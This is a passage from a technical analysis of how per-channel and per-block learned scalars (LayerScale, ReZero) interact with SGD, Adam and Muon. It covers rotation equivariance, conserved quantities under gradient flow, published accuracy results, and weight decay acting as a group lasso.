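A matrix with two output channels and one input shows the difference. Let $W=(1,1)^\top$, $G=(1,-1)^\top$ and $c=0.1$. The ordinary term is $(0.01,-0.01)$ and the scalar term is $(1,-1)$, which sum to $(1.01,-1.01)$. After a 45-degree rotation, $W=(1.41,0)^\top$ and $G=(0,-1.41)^\top$. Both products $W_i\cdot G_i$ are now zero, so only the ordinary term remains, and the step is $(0.01,-0.01)$ when rotated back. The two networks compute the same function, but their first steps differ in length by a factor of 101.

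ReZero does not have this problem. With $V=\alpha W$, the bracket becomes

$$\alpha^2G+\langle W,G\rangle W,\qquad \langle W,G\rangle=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}G_{ij}.$$

Rotating both matrices leaves $\langle W,G\rangle$ unchanged, so the whole step rotates with the network.

With SGD, the symmetry fails in LayerScale because of the parameterization, not the optimizer, so the result is consistent with SGD's rotation equivariance. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that if we rotate the parameters and the loss function together, SGD's path rotates too. The two LayerScale runs use the same architecture and therefore the same loss function, so their paths can correspond only if rotating the weights leaves that function unchanged. This holds in a plain network, but in a LayerScale network it holds only while the scalars are equal, and the gradient for $\lambda$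 measures how the loss changes as they become unequal.

### What gradient flow conserves

In the limit of small steps, SGD becomes gradient flow, in which the factors change continuously:

$$\dot\lambda_i=-W_i\cdot G_i,\qquad \dot W_i=-\lambda_iG_i .$$

Both $\lambda_i^2$ and $|W_i|^2$ then change at the rate $-2\lambda_i(W_i\cdot G_i)$, so their difference stays constant:

$$C_i=\lambda_i^2-|W_i|^2 .$$

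Each channel has one such constant, whatever the loss and the rest of the network. If the scalar also multiplies a bias $b_i$, then $b_i^2$ is added to $|W_i|^2$ in the constant. For ReZero the constant is $\alpha^2-\|W\|_F^2$, where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. For a gain shared by several matrices, the constant is $\gamma_j^2$ minus the squared lengths of all the columns the gain multiplies.

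Together with $|V_i|=|\lambda_i||W_i|$, the constant fixes the size of each factor:

$$\lambda_i^2=\tfrac12\Big(C_i+\sqrt{C_i^2+4|V_i|^2}\Big).$$

The motion of $V_i$ therefore depends on $C_i$ as well as on $V_i$ and $G_i$, and measuring the network's outputs at initialization would not reveal $C_i$. A row of length 0.1 could have $\lambda=1$ and $|W|=0.1$, which gives $C=0.99$, or $\lambda=0.1$ and $|W|=1$, which gives $C=-0.99$. Both versions change length at the same rate for the same gradient, because $\lambda^2+|W|^2$ is 1.01 in each. But the factor on the perpendicular part is 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, so the first turns 100 times as fast. If training stretches both rows to length 1, the factors become 1.61 and 0.62, and the first row still turns 2.6 times as fast. Growth therefore weakens the effect of the initial split but does not remove it.

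*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós et al., 2024) solves this model exactly for one linear neuron, $f(x)=a\,w^\top x$, trained on squared error. With separate learning rates for the two factors, the conserved quantity is $\eta_wa^2-\eta_a|w|^2$, so giving the scalar its own learning rate has an effect similar to changing the initial split. When this quantity is large and positive, the product $aw$ follows ordinary gradient descent. When it is large and negative, as in LayerScale, the product first moves along its initial direction and only later turns toward the solution, and the turn takes longer as the quantity becomes more negative.

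The split can change which solution training reaches as well as the path it takes. Kunin and colleagues prove that when many weight vectors fit the data, the conserved quantity determines which one gradient flow reaches. A strongly negative value favours solutions close to the initial direction over solutions with a small norm. They also trained wide two-layer ReLU networks on data from a narrow "teacher" network. With a small overall scale, the networks' neurons aligned with the teacher's neurons when the initial split made the first layer learn faster, but not when it made the second layer learn faster.

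In a transformer, the conservation law still holds for each channel, but the exact paths no longer apply, because $G$ depends on all the other weights. Training also takes finite steps, and one SGD step changes $C_i$ by $\eta^2\big[(W_i\cdot G_i)^2-\lambda_i^2|G_i|^2\big]$. This change is small for a single step but can add up over a long run. Weight decay also changes $C_i$.

### Fixed scales act as learning rates

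Suppose the scale is a fixed constant $c$, so that $V=cW$. As in the earlier example of a single weight $w=0.1\,v$, SGD moves $V$ by $-\eta c^2G$. One factor of $c$ comes from the gradient, and the other comes from converting the step in $W$ into a step in $V$. Adam's division cancels the first factor but not the second, so a fixed scale multiplies the effective learning rate by $c^2$ under SGD and by $c$ under Adam.

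Fixed per-channel scales give each row its own effective learning rate. If $\lambda=(10,1)$, the first row's rate is 100 times the second's under SGD and 10 times under Adam. In *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved the SGD result, with or without momentum, and used it to remove scales from a network. They start from a convolutional block whose parallel branches have constant scales, merge the branches into one kernel, and multiply the kernel's gradients by constants. For two branches with scales $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$, the constant is $\alpha_A^2+\alpha_B^2$. For per-channel scales, each output channel gets its own constant. If training starts from the merged weights, the merged network gives the same outputs as the original after every step in exact arithmetic.

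In the same paper, Ding and colleagues replaced each layer's per-channel scales with their average, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 78.47% to 77.40%. The network was a plain stack of convolutions in both cases, so the scales could affect the result only through the initial weights and the gradient multipliers.

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the corresponding rule for Adam. If we divide a layer's fixed multiplier by $k$ and multiply its initial weights by $k$, the function stays the same. To keep the training the same, we must also multiply the learning rate by $k^2$ for SGD and by $k$ for Adam. Adafactor, an optimizer that makes each update proportional to the current size of the weights, needs no change to its learning rate.

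These equivalences are easy to break in practice. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that gradient clipping can break them. Clipping shrinks all gradients by the same factor when their combined length exceeds a limit. A fixed scale on one matrix changes how much that matrix contributes to the combined length, so it can change how much every other parameter's gradient shrinks.

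### Adam's first step with a learned scale

On its first step, Adam agrees with sign descent, which looks only at the signs of the gradients, as *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) points out. Each parameter moves by almost exactly $\eta$, provided its gradient is well above $\epsilon$. For a positive $\lambda_i$, let $s_i$ be the sign of $W_i\cdot G_i$ and $t_{ij}$ the sign of $G_{ij}$. The new effective weight is

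$$(\lambda_i-\eta s_i)(W_{ij}-\eta t_{ij})=V_{ij}-\eta s_iW_{ij}-\eta\lambda_it_{ij}+\eta^2s_it_{ij}.$$

The three changes come from the scalar's update, the matrix's update, and the product of the two updates. The table gives the size of each change for entries of $W$ near 0.02. The LayerScale rows start from $\lambda=10^{-5}$, and the SGD row assumes 1,024 inputs per channel and gradients of $10^{-4}$ in $G$.

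| Setting | Through the scalar | Through the matrix | Product of both changes | Same step without a scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerScale, Adam, $\eta=10^{-3}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| LayerScale, Adam, $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $10^{-11}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Gain starting at 1, Adam, $\eta=10^{-3}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
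| LayerScale, SGD, $\eta=0.1$ | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-15}$ | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $10^{-5}$ |

In the first row, the entry of $V$ starts at $2\times10^{-7}$, so the change of $2\times10^{-5}$ is 100 times its initial size, but only a fiftieth of the change Adam would make to a weight without a scalar. Nearly all of the change comes from the scalar, so the row of $V$ roughly keeps its random direction while its length grows about a hundredfold. A gain that starts at 1 contributes only 2% as much to Adam's first step as the matrix does, so any large effect has to build up over many steps.

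The first gradient can also set the sign of a channel. Adam's first step moves the scalar by 0.001, from 0.00001 to either 0.00101 or −0.00099. If $W_i\cdot G_i$ is positive, the scalar turns negative and reverses the block's contribution to that channel. Adam moves every scalar equally far, whether this dot product is $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-6}$. SGD moves the scalar in proportion to the dot product, so a scalar with a weak gradient would barely change.

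When a step reverses a scalar's sign, Adam still updates the matrix using the old sign, so the product term raises the loss in that channel. The term is small for each entry, but its sign relative to the gradient is consistent, so its effects add up across the row. With 1,024 inputs and gradients of equal size $g$, the scalar's change lowers the loss by about $0.0005g$ per channel on average. The product term lowers it by a further $0.001g$ in a channel that keeps its sign and raises it by $0.001g$ in a channel that reverses. To first order, an average reversed channel therefore raises the loss slightly on this step. On the next step, the gradient for $W$ uses the scalar's new sign.

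Later steps are less regular, because Adam averages past gradients. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) compared Adam with Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, in language models with 160 million parameters. Signum closed 96% of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam, but Adam reached the same perplexity as Signum with only three quarters of the training budget. Sign descent is therefore a useful but inexact guide to Adam's later behaviour.

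Sign descent mostly breaks the conservation law. With a single input, a different quantity, $|\lambda|-|W|$, is constant because $|\lambda|$ and $|W|$ grow or shrink together at the same rate. With many inputs, this difference is no longer constant, because some entries of the row grow while others shrink, and the scalar follows only the sign of a dot product over the whole row. The split still affects each step. An entry of $V$ equal to 0.02 could have $\lambda=1$ and $W=0.02$, or $\lambda=0.02$ and $W=1$. In the first case, the matrix moves $V$ by $\eta$ and the scalar moves it by $0.02\eta$. In the second, the matrix moves $V$ by $0.02\eta$ and the scalar moves it by $\eta$.

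Gradient noise matters too, because Adam takes smaller steps when successive gradients disagree. A row's scalar has a less noisy gradient than the row's entries only once the row has lined up with the average gradient. Velikanov and colleagues argue that the scalar's gradient is less noisy because it sums over the whole row, but this does not follow for a random row. The sum weights each entry's gradient by the entry itself, so when the entries are random, the signal partly cancels just as independent noise does, and the ratio between them is typically the same as for a single entry.

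### Warm-up, epsilon and a start at zero

Training runs usually begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. Suppose it rises by $10^{-6}$ per step and reaches $10^{-3}$ after 1,000 steps. The first step then changes a LayerScale entry of $10^{-5}$ by only a tenth, and the product term is negligible, as the second row of the table shows. But if the gradient keeps its sign, the scalar has moved by $1.5\times10^{-5}$ after five steps and crossed zero. With warm-up, several gradients, rather than one, determine the channel's sign. With the starting value of 0.1 that LayerScale uses in shallower networks, the scalar would take about 100 steps to change sign even at the full learning rate.

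Adam's $\epsilon$ also slows the matrix at the start of training, but barely affects the scalar. The matrix receives the gradient $\lambda_iG_{ij}$. If $G_{ij}=10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_i=10^{-5}$, this is $10^{-9}$, a tenth of the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, and Adam's first step is only about $0.09\eta$. The scalar's gradient is not multiplied by $\lambda_i$ and stays far above $\epsilon$. Without warm-up, the matrix is slowed for only one step, because the scalar's size is then near $10^{-3}$ and the matrix gradient is about $10^{-7}$. With the warm-up above, a scalar whose gradient keeps its sign takes about 14 steps to reach $10^{-4}$, where the matrix gradient equals $\epsilon$.

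Everett and colleagues found that this can matter in full-sized models. They trained transformers under pairs of parameterizations that should behave identically under the fixed-scale rule. The losses in a pair differed clearly with Adam's default $\epsilon$ but were about equal after the researchers adjusted $\epsilon$ for each layer. They also proposed Adam-atan2, which replaces the division in Adam's update with an arctangent function. It needs no $\epsilon$, so multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by a constant leaves its update unchanged up to rounding. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) handles the problem by rescaling the gradients before the optimizer uses them, in addition to making the changes to the multiplier, initial weights and learning rate.

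ReZero is the extreme case. At $\alpha=0$ the gradient for $W$ is exactly zero, as Bachlechner and colleagues note for all the weights inside the block. Only the scalar moves on the first step:

$$\text{SGD: } V=-\eta\langle W,G\rangle W,\qquad \text{Adam: } V=-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\langle W,G\rangle\big)W .$$

In both cases the effective matrix becomes a multiple of the random initial matrix. With Adam, the gradient determines only the sign of that multiple, or the sign for each channel with LayerScale. The matrix starts to move on the second step. Adam's averages include the zero gradient from the first step, so with the default settings and a gradient well above $\epsilon$, an entry moves by about $0.74\eta$ rather than $\eta$. When Bachlechner and colleagues trained one image classifier on an accelerated schedule, training diverged easily unless the scalars had a small, constant learning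 rate.

### Random and constant starting values

Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance have no preferred direction, even after they are all multiplied by the same constant. LayerScale with Gaussian weights therefore starts without preferred axes. Random signs on the scales would not change this, since flipping the sign of a Gaussian row leaves its distribution unchanged.

Random sizes are different. Suppose half of the entries of $\lambda$ start at 2 and half at 1. In a wide network, a block's output on one input is then a mixture of Gaussian coordinates with variances in the ratio 4 to 1, and its kurtosis is

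$$3\,\frac{\frac12(2^4+1^4)}{\big(\frac12(2^2+1^2)\big)^2}=4.08 .$$

The excess kurtosis is 1.08 before any training, so we cannot attribute all of the alignment found in an experiment that starts from random per-channel scales to the optimizer. Unlike equal scales, random scales also distinguish particular channels before training.

Checking the effective weights at initialization is not enough to rule this out. Suppose $\lambda=(10,1)$ and the entries in the first row of $W$ are a tenth the size of those in the second, so that both rows of $V$ have entries of typical size 0.02. The initial function has no preferred axes and the kurtosis is 3. But under SGD, the factor $\lambda_i^2$ makes the first row of $V$ turn 100 times as fast as the second for the same gradient. The matrix part of Adam's first step is also 10 times as large in the first channel. To avoid hidden preferences, both the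 scalars and the distribution of $W$ must be the same for all channels.

### Muon and the equivariance of each combination

Muon's step rotates with the gradient for any momentum matrix $M=USV^\top$, as it did in the earlier two-channel example (here $V$ comes from the singular value decomposition and is not the effective weight). A rotation $Q$ gives $QM=(QU)SV^\top$, so the update $UV^\top$ becomes $QUV^\top$. A fixed scale $c$ shared by all channels cancels when Muon replaces $M$ with $UV^\top$, so it multiplies the effective learning rate by $c$, as under Adam. Unequal scales do not cancel, because the gradient for $W$ is then $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)G$ and the scales change its singular vectors as well as its singular values.

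Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, states a general criterion for updates that depend only on the current gradient. Adapted to rotations that act on the rows of $G$, it says that an update is equivariant exactly when it has the form

$$G\,H(G^\top G)$$

for some matrix function $H$. Rotation leaves $G^\top G$ unchanged, because $(QG)^\top QG=G^\top G$. Plain SGD has a constant $H$, and for a gradient with independent columns Muon has $H=\eta(G^\top G)^{-1/2}$. Fixed per-channel scales under SGD give $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda^2)G$, with the factor on the wrong side of $G$, and this fails unless all the scales have the same size.

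Singh classifies gradient descent, momentum, Muon and Shampoo as equivariant, along with a version of Adam that uses one second-moment estimate for all coordinates. Ordinary Adam, RMSProp, sign descent, Lion and Adafactor are not. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed at the start only by a rotation inside each attention head, which leaves the function unchanged. On the first step, Adam separated the pairs by about four orders of magnitude more than it separated models with a tiny random difference. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices had a relative difference of 56%. Gradient descent kept the difference between its pairs within the level of the random perturbation. These rotations act on the coordinates inside a head, not on the residual stream, but Adam's entry-by-entry division causes the separation in the same way.

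In another of Singh's experiments, the optimizers had to recover a hidden rank-3 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. Making Adam's second-moment estimate gradually more uniform across coordinates lowered its error from 0.570 to 0.201. But equivariance did not guarantee low error, since Shampoo with a fixed damping constant did worse than Adam in most of the problem sizes tested.

The table combines these results for the output matrix of one block. It shows whether training is equivariant under rotations of the residual stream, given Gaussian initialization. In the last column, Muon trains the matrix and Adam trains any learned scalars.

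| Scalar on the block output | SGD with momentum | Adam | Adam with one shared second moment | Muon and Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one fixed scalar | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One learned scalar (ReZero) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed per-channel scalars of unequal size | No | No | No | No |
| Learned per-channel scalars (LayerScale) | No | No | No | No |

ReZero stays equivariant in the table's last column even though Adam trains its scalar. The scalar's gradient, $\langle W,G\rangle$, is the same in both runs, so Adam updates it identically. Normalization gains belong in the table's bottom row, but they scale the matrix's columns instead of its rows.

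An entire transformer trained with Muon is usually not equivariant, because Adam still trains the embedding, the unembedding and the gains, and its updates depend on the stream's axes. Orvieto and Gower describe Scion, a related optimizer whose proponents claim it depends less on Adam and use an architecture without normalization gains. Removing the gains removes the per-channel scalars, but full equivariance would also require embedding and unembedding updates that do not depend on the stream's axes.

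## What LayerScale and ReZero change in practice

ReZero gives each block one scalar shared by all channels, so its results show how much a foldable scalar can change training without per-channel scaling. Comparing LayerScale with a single scalar per block shows the effect of giving each channel its own scalar.

### ReZero: one scalar per block

Bachlechner and colleagues motivate the start at zero with a toy network of $L$ layers, each with one neuron, that all share one weight $w$ and one scalar $\alpha$. Each layer multiplies its input by $1+\alpha w$, so the output is

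$$x_L=(1+\alpha w)^L x_0 .$$

An ordinary residual network has $\alpha=1$ throughout. If $w$ starts near 1, each layer doubles its input, and 32 layers multiply it by about four billion. The gradient for $w$ contains the factor $(1+w)^{L-1}$, so the learning rate must shrink exponentially with depth. If $\alpha$ starts at zero instead, the output equals the input at any depth. The first gradient for $\alpha$ is $L\,w\,x_0\,C'(x_L)$, where $C$ is the loss. It grows only linearly with $L$, so a learning rate that shrinks polynomially with depth is small enough.

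This argument supports starting close to the identity function, but it does not show that the network needs a scalar. Only the product $v=\alpha w$ affects the output. If we train $v$ directly and start it at zero, its first gradient is $L\,x_0\,C'(x_L)$, which also grows only linearly with $L$. If $w$ starts at 1, the first step of gradient descent gives the same $v$ whether we train $v$ directly or train $\alpha$ and $w$ separately.

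Bachlechner and colleagues tested ReZero with a different optimizer for each type of network, using Adagrad for fully connected networks. Like Adam, Adagrad divides each weight's step by a measure of its past gradients. A 32-layer ReZero network fitted the CIFAR-10 dataset of small images 7 to 15 times faster than versions with plain layers, residual connections or LayerNorm. They also trained a 10,000-layer ReZero network until it overfitted the training set.

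For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 they used SGD with momentum. ReZero sped up the early part of training in all four networks and lowered the final error in three:

| Network | Error without ReZero | Error with ReZero | Epochs to 80% accuracy, without | Epochs to 80% accuracy, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 6.27% | 6.58% | 20 | 15 |
| ResNet-110 | 6.24% | 5.93% | 23 | 14 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 6.38% | 5.43% | 26 | 12 |
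| Pre-activation ResNet-50 | 5.37% | 4.80% | 26 | 17 |

The researchers also tried Fixup initialization, which sets the last layer of each block to zero and gives each block a scalar that starts at 1. With Fixup, ResNet-56 reached 80% accuracy after 13 epochs and ResNet-110 after 15, about as fast as with ReZero. This suggests that most of the speed comes from starting near the identity function, whether the zero is in a scalar or a matrix. Fixup's final errors were higher than ReZero's, at 7.26% and 7.10%, but Fixup also removes batch normalization, which ReZero keeps. Starting the per-channel gains of each block's last normalization at zero did not help here. ResNet-56 took 39 epochs to reach 80% accuracy and finished with an error of 7.84%.

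The ReZero transformer experiments used LAMB, a relative of Adam that also adjusts each layer's step to the size of its weights. The original 12-layer transformer with warm-up needed 13,690 iterations to reach 1.2 bits per byte on enwiki8, a dataset of Wikipedia text, and the ReZero version needed 8,800. ReZero also drops LayerNorm, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scalars. A more informative comparison is with a ReZero transformer whose scalars started at 1 instead of 0, which needed 14,506 iterations. Both ReZero versions have the same parameters and can compute the same functions, so the speedup depends on the scalars' starting value rather than on their presence alone.

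The starting value matters more in deeper networks. At 64 layers, the ReZero version whose scalars started at 1 diverged, as did the original transformer. The version whose scalars started at zero reached 1.11 bits per byte on the test set, and a 128-layer version reached 1.08. At 12 layers, the original transformer and both ReZero versions all finished at 1.17, so starting at zero saved time but didn't improve the final result.

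The scalars rose quickly from near zero, peaked and then shrank to an average size of 0.09 at 12 layers and 0.02 at 64, roughly one divided by the number of layers. When they started at 1 instead, those in the 12-layer model fell to small values over about the first 50 iterations.

### LayerScale: one scalar per channel

Touvron and colleagues designed LayerScale to group the updates of weights that share an output channel, since each scalar rescales a whole row of weights. They tested it at four depths on DeiT-Small, an image transformer, trained with AdamW on ImageNet. ReZero and Fixup did not converge in their original forms, so they added LayerNorm and warm-up back. They also adjusted the rate of stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training, for each method.

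The table combines their main and appendix results. The numbers are accuracies in percent, and $\varepsilon$ is LayerScale's starting value at each depth.

| Scalars | 12 blocks | 18 blocks | 24 blocks | 36 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| One per block, from 0 (ReZero) | 78.3 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| One per block, from $\varepsilon$ | 80.4 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
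| One per block, from 1 (Fixup) | 80.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| One per channel, from 0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| One per channel, random from 0 to $2\varepsilon$ | 80.2 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| One per channel, from $\varepsilon$ (LayerScale) | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
| One per channel, fixed at LayerScale's final values | 80.6 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Value of $\varepsilon$ | $0.1$ | $0.1$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

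At 12 and 18 blocks, LayerScale beats a single scalar with the same starting value by only 0.1 points. That is probably noise, since Touvron and colleagues describe a difference of 0.13 points elsewhere in the paper as "likely not significant". At 24 and 36 blocks, the advantage is 1.3 points.

The advantage of giving each channel its own scalar seems to depend more on a small starting value than on depth. The two are hard to separate in the networks whose starting value falls from 0.1 to $10^{-5}$ between 18 and 24 blocks. But when the scalars start at zero at every depth, giving each channel its own adds 1.4 points at 12 and 18 blocks, 1.3 at 24 and 1.1 at 36, so it helps even in shallow networks.

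The update equations suggest a possible reason. When the scalars start very small, nearly all of the early change in the effective weights comes through them. A vector of scalars can change the size and sign of each channel separately, while a single scalar can only rescale or reverse the whole random output matrix.

Fixup still achieves much of the gain without a separate scalar for each channel. It scores higher than LayerScale at 12 and 18 blocks, 0.1 points lower at 24 and 0.5 points lower at 36. Fixup also changes the initialization of other layers and adds biases, so its results do not isolate the effect of the scalar. But they show that LayerScale's 1.3-point advantage over a single scalar at 36 blocks depends on how the rest of the block is initialized.

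The random start also deserves attention, because it makes channels unequal before training. With Gaussian weights and scalars drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\varepsilon$, a block's initial output has a kurtosis of

$$3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^4]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]^2}=3\cdot\frac{16/5}{(4/3)^2}=5.4$$

instead of 3. Yet this version scored 0.3 to 0.9 points below ordinary LayerScale, so greater inequality between channels at the start did not bring better accuracy.

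LayerScale helps deep networks partly by making training more stable. In a 36-block model with a few changes to its attention layers, training failed with an accuracy of 69.9%. With LayerScale, the same model finished training at 80.5%, and a higher rate of stochastic depth then raised this to 83.0%. LayerScale also evened out the blocks' contributions. In a trained 36-block network with LayerScale, the norm of a block's output was on average about 20% of the norm of the residual stream it was added to, and this ratio varied less between layers than in a network without LayerScale.

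### What the control with fixed scalars isolates

LayerScale could help because it finds a good weighting of the channels or because it changes how the other weights train. To distinguish these explanations, Touvron and colleagues took the scalars from a trained LayerScale network, fixed them at their final values and trained the network again. The retrained network did about as well as the original at 12 and 18 blocks. It scored 1.2 points lower at 24 blocks and 1.3 points lower at 36, where it was also 0.3 points below the network without scalars.

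The final weighting therefore cannot by itself explain the gain in deep networks. The researchers conclude that the way the scalars evolve during training helps. But in their control the scalars neither learn nor start small, so either change could have caused the loss of accuracy. Replaying the scalars' recorded values in a new run would keep the small start and gradual growth but remove the learning. Starting the scalars at their final values and letting them learn would test the opposite combination.

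Under Adam, a fixed scalar also multiplies its row's effective learning rate, so rows with large scalars train faster from the first step, whereas in the original run all rows started with the same scalar. The final values from the first run may also suit that network's rows better than the second's. If the second run starts from new Gaussian weights, the signs of the scalars make no statistical difference, because flipping the sign of a Gaussian row leaves its distribution unchanged.

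The control also does not test whether having a separate scalar for each channel matters. Replacing the fixed scalars in each block with their average, as Ding and colleagues did in a convolutional network, would have tested this.

The comparison between LayerScale and no scalars has a similar weakness. LayerScale multiplies each block's initial output by $\varepsilon$, while the network without scalars starts with unscaled outputs. Multiplying the plain network's initial output matrices by $\varepsilon$ would give it the same initial function as LayerScale, so any remaining difference in accuracy would come from how the scalars change the updates.

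### LayerScale in 2025 and 2026

LayerScale has become common in image models. Wang and colleagues list DINOv3, its predecessor DINOv2 and the classifier DeiT-III among the models that use it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, trained without labels using AdamW. *Growing to See* (2026) follows the public DINOv3 recipe for a 24-layer network and initializes LayerScale at $10^{-5}$, the value Touvron and colleagues chose for that depth in 2021.

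ViT-5, an image transformer by Wang and colleagues, also includes LayerScale. They pretrained it with LAMB and fine-tuned it with AdamW. Removing LayerScale lowered accuracy from 82.16% to 82.01% in the small model, from 84.16% to 83.86% in the base model and from 84.86% to 84.41% in the large one. The small and base models have 12 layers each, so depth cannot explain why the effect was larger in the base model. LayerScale's starting value made a modest difference. The base model scored 84.16% with $10^{-4}$, 84.05% with $10^{-5}$ and 84.01% with $10^{-6}$, all better than without LayerScale.

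Replacing LayerScale with post-normalization changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points at any of the three sizes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods help for a similar reason, since both control the scale of the block's output. But their post-normalization also has a learned gain for each channel, so the comparison cannot show whether scaling each channel separately matters.

LayerScale improved results with an ordinary MLP but worsened them with SwiGLU, a type of MLP in which one set of hidden activations multiplies another. In the base model, LayerScale raised accuracy by 0.30 points with the ordinary MLP but lowered it by 0.24 points with SwiGLU. In image generation, LayerScale improved FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, from 15.80 to 14.57 with the ordinary MLP but worsened it from 15.48 to 16.22 with SwiGLU.

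Wang and colleagues call the harm from combining LayerScale with SwiGLU "over-gating" and attribute it to activations becoming too sparse. Sparsity alone doesn't fully explain the harm, because LayerScale folds into the output matrix, so a SwiGLU network without it can represent exactly the same sparse activations. The harm must come from how the combination affects training.

This matters for language models, which often use SwiGLU and have rarely adopted LayerScale. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested LayerScale in a 24-layer, 1.2-billion-parameter language model with SwiGLU. They trained every variant with AdamW on the same 23 billion tokens, using the same training settings. The model with LayerScale averaged 47.38% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 48.29% for the baseline, and the drop was spread fairly evenly across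 them. They did not test LayerScale in their 3-billion-parameter model.

The difference is 4.42 times the standard deviation of the baseline's three runs, and Zhao and colleagues report it as significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. But they trained LayerScale only once, and a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. A t-test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.06 before the correction. Estimating the noise from all three configurations that they trained three times lowers the p-value to about 0.003, or 0.06 after the correction. LayerScale probably did hurt this model, but more runs are needed to be sure.

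Zhao and colleagues do not settle the cause, but they suggest that blocks with a small starting scale may train more slowly and not catch up within the training budget. They tested only one starting value for LayerScale, $10^{-4}$. They attribute this value to the original LayerScale paper, but Touvron and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for 24 layers there. Another possible cause is the clash with SwiGLU that Wang and colleagues found in image models. Varying both the starting value and the type of MLP could separate these explanations.

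### Accuracy and outlier channels

Because LayerScale's scalars can be folded into the weights, these gains and losses show that it affects optimization, including where training starts. Accuracy can't show whether LayerScale aligns features with channels, because randomly rotating the residual stream after folding would remove any alignment and leave accuracy unchanged. Detecting alignment requires measuring the activations.

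No published study appears to have measured outlier channels in otherwise identical models with and without LayerScale. Outlier channels occur in both kinds of model. In DINOv3, which has LayerScale, Siméoni and colleagues found a few channels with extreme values that persisted across layers. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found channels that stay unusually large for most tokens in several language models that add block outputs directly to the residual stream, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. Outlier channels therefore don't require LayerScale, but these models differ in too many other ways to show whether LayerScale makes the channels stronger or weaker.

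The nearest controlled experiment tests a different per-channel scalar, a learned vector that Qiu and colleagues added to multiply the stream just before each RMSNorm. In a language model with 2 billion parameters, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954. They argue that outlier channels serve to raise the RMS, which shrinks the other channels after normalization. The vector can have the same effect by enlarging a channel just before normalization, so such large values in the stream are no longer necessary. In one model, an entry of the vector grew to 7.19. Unlike LayerScale, this kind of scalar generally cannot be folded into the weights, so LayerScale's effect on outlier channels could differ considerably.

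## Weight decay and the learned size of each channel

A foldable scalar can also single out coordinates through weight decay. Weight decay acts on the parameters the optimizer stores, so its effect depends on how we split the effective weight $V=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)W$ between $\lambda$ and $W$. As before, $\rho$ is the decay coefficient, which many papers call $\lambda$. We worked out the derivations and small examples below by hand unless we name a source.

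### An L2 penalty on both factors

Suppose we add an L2 penalty on the scalars and the matrix to the loss:

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\big(\lambda_i^2+|W_i|^2\big).$$

The rest of the loss depends only on $V$, so at a minimum the two factors must produce $V$ at the lowest possible penalty. Since $|V_i|=|\lambda_i||W_i|$, we can write

$$\lambda_i^2+|W_i|^2=\big(|\lambda_i|-|W_i|\big)^2+2|V_i|\;\ge\;2|V_i| .$$

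The two sides are equal when $|\lambda_i|=|W_i|=\sqrt{|V_i|}$. At a minimum, the penalty is therefore

$$\rho\sum_i|V_i| ,$$

which statisticians call a group lasso. Without the scalars, the same coefficient would give $\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i|V_i|^2$, or $\frac{\rho}{2}\|V\|_F^2$. With one scalar $\alpha$ for the whole matrix, as in ReZero, the same argument gives $\rho\|V\|_F$.

The group lasso depends on the basis, but the Frobenius norm does not. Take a two-channel matrix and rotate its output by 45 degrees:

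$$V=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad QV=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $V$ have lengths 3 and 1, which sum to 4. Both rows of $QV$ have length 2.24, and their lengths sum to 4.47. The Frobenius norm is 3.16 in both cases. If we rotate the rest of the network to match, the network's outputs stay the same, but the group lasso penalty on this matrix rises by 12%.

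More generally, the sum of row lengths is smallest when the rows are perpendicular to each other. The squared row lengths are the diagonal entries of $QVV^\top Q^\top$. Their total is fixed, so the sum of their square roots falls as they become more uneven, and they are most uneven when the off-diagonal entries are zero. The penalty is therefore lowest for rotations that put each of a block's main output directions on its own channel. But all blocks share one stream, so a rotation that lowers the penalty for one block may raise it for another. When all the singular values of a square $V$ are equal, every rotation has the same penalty.

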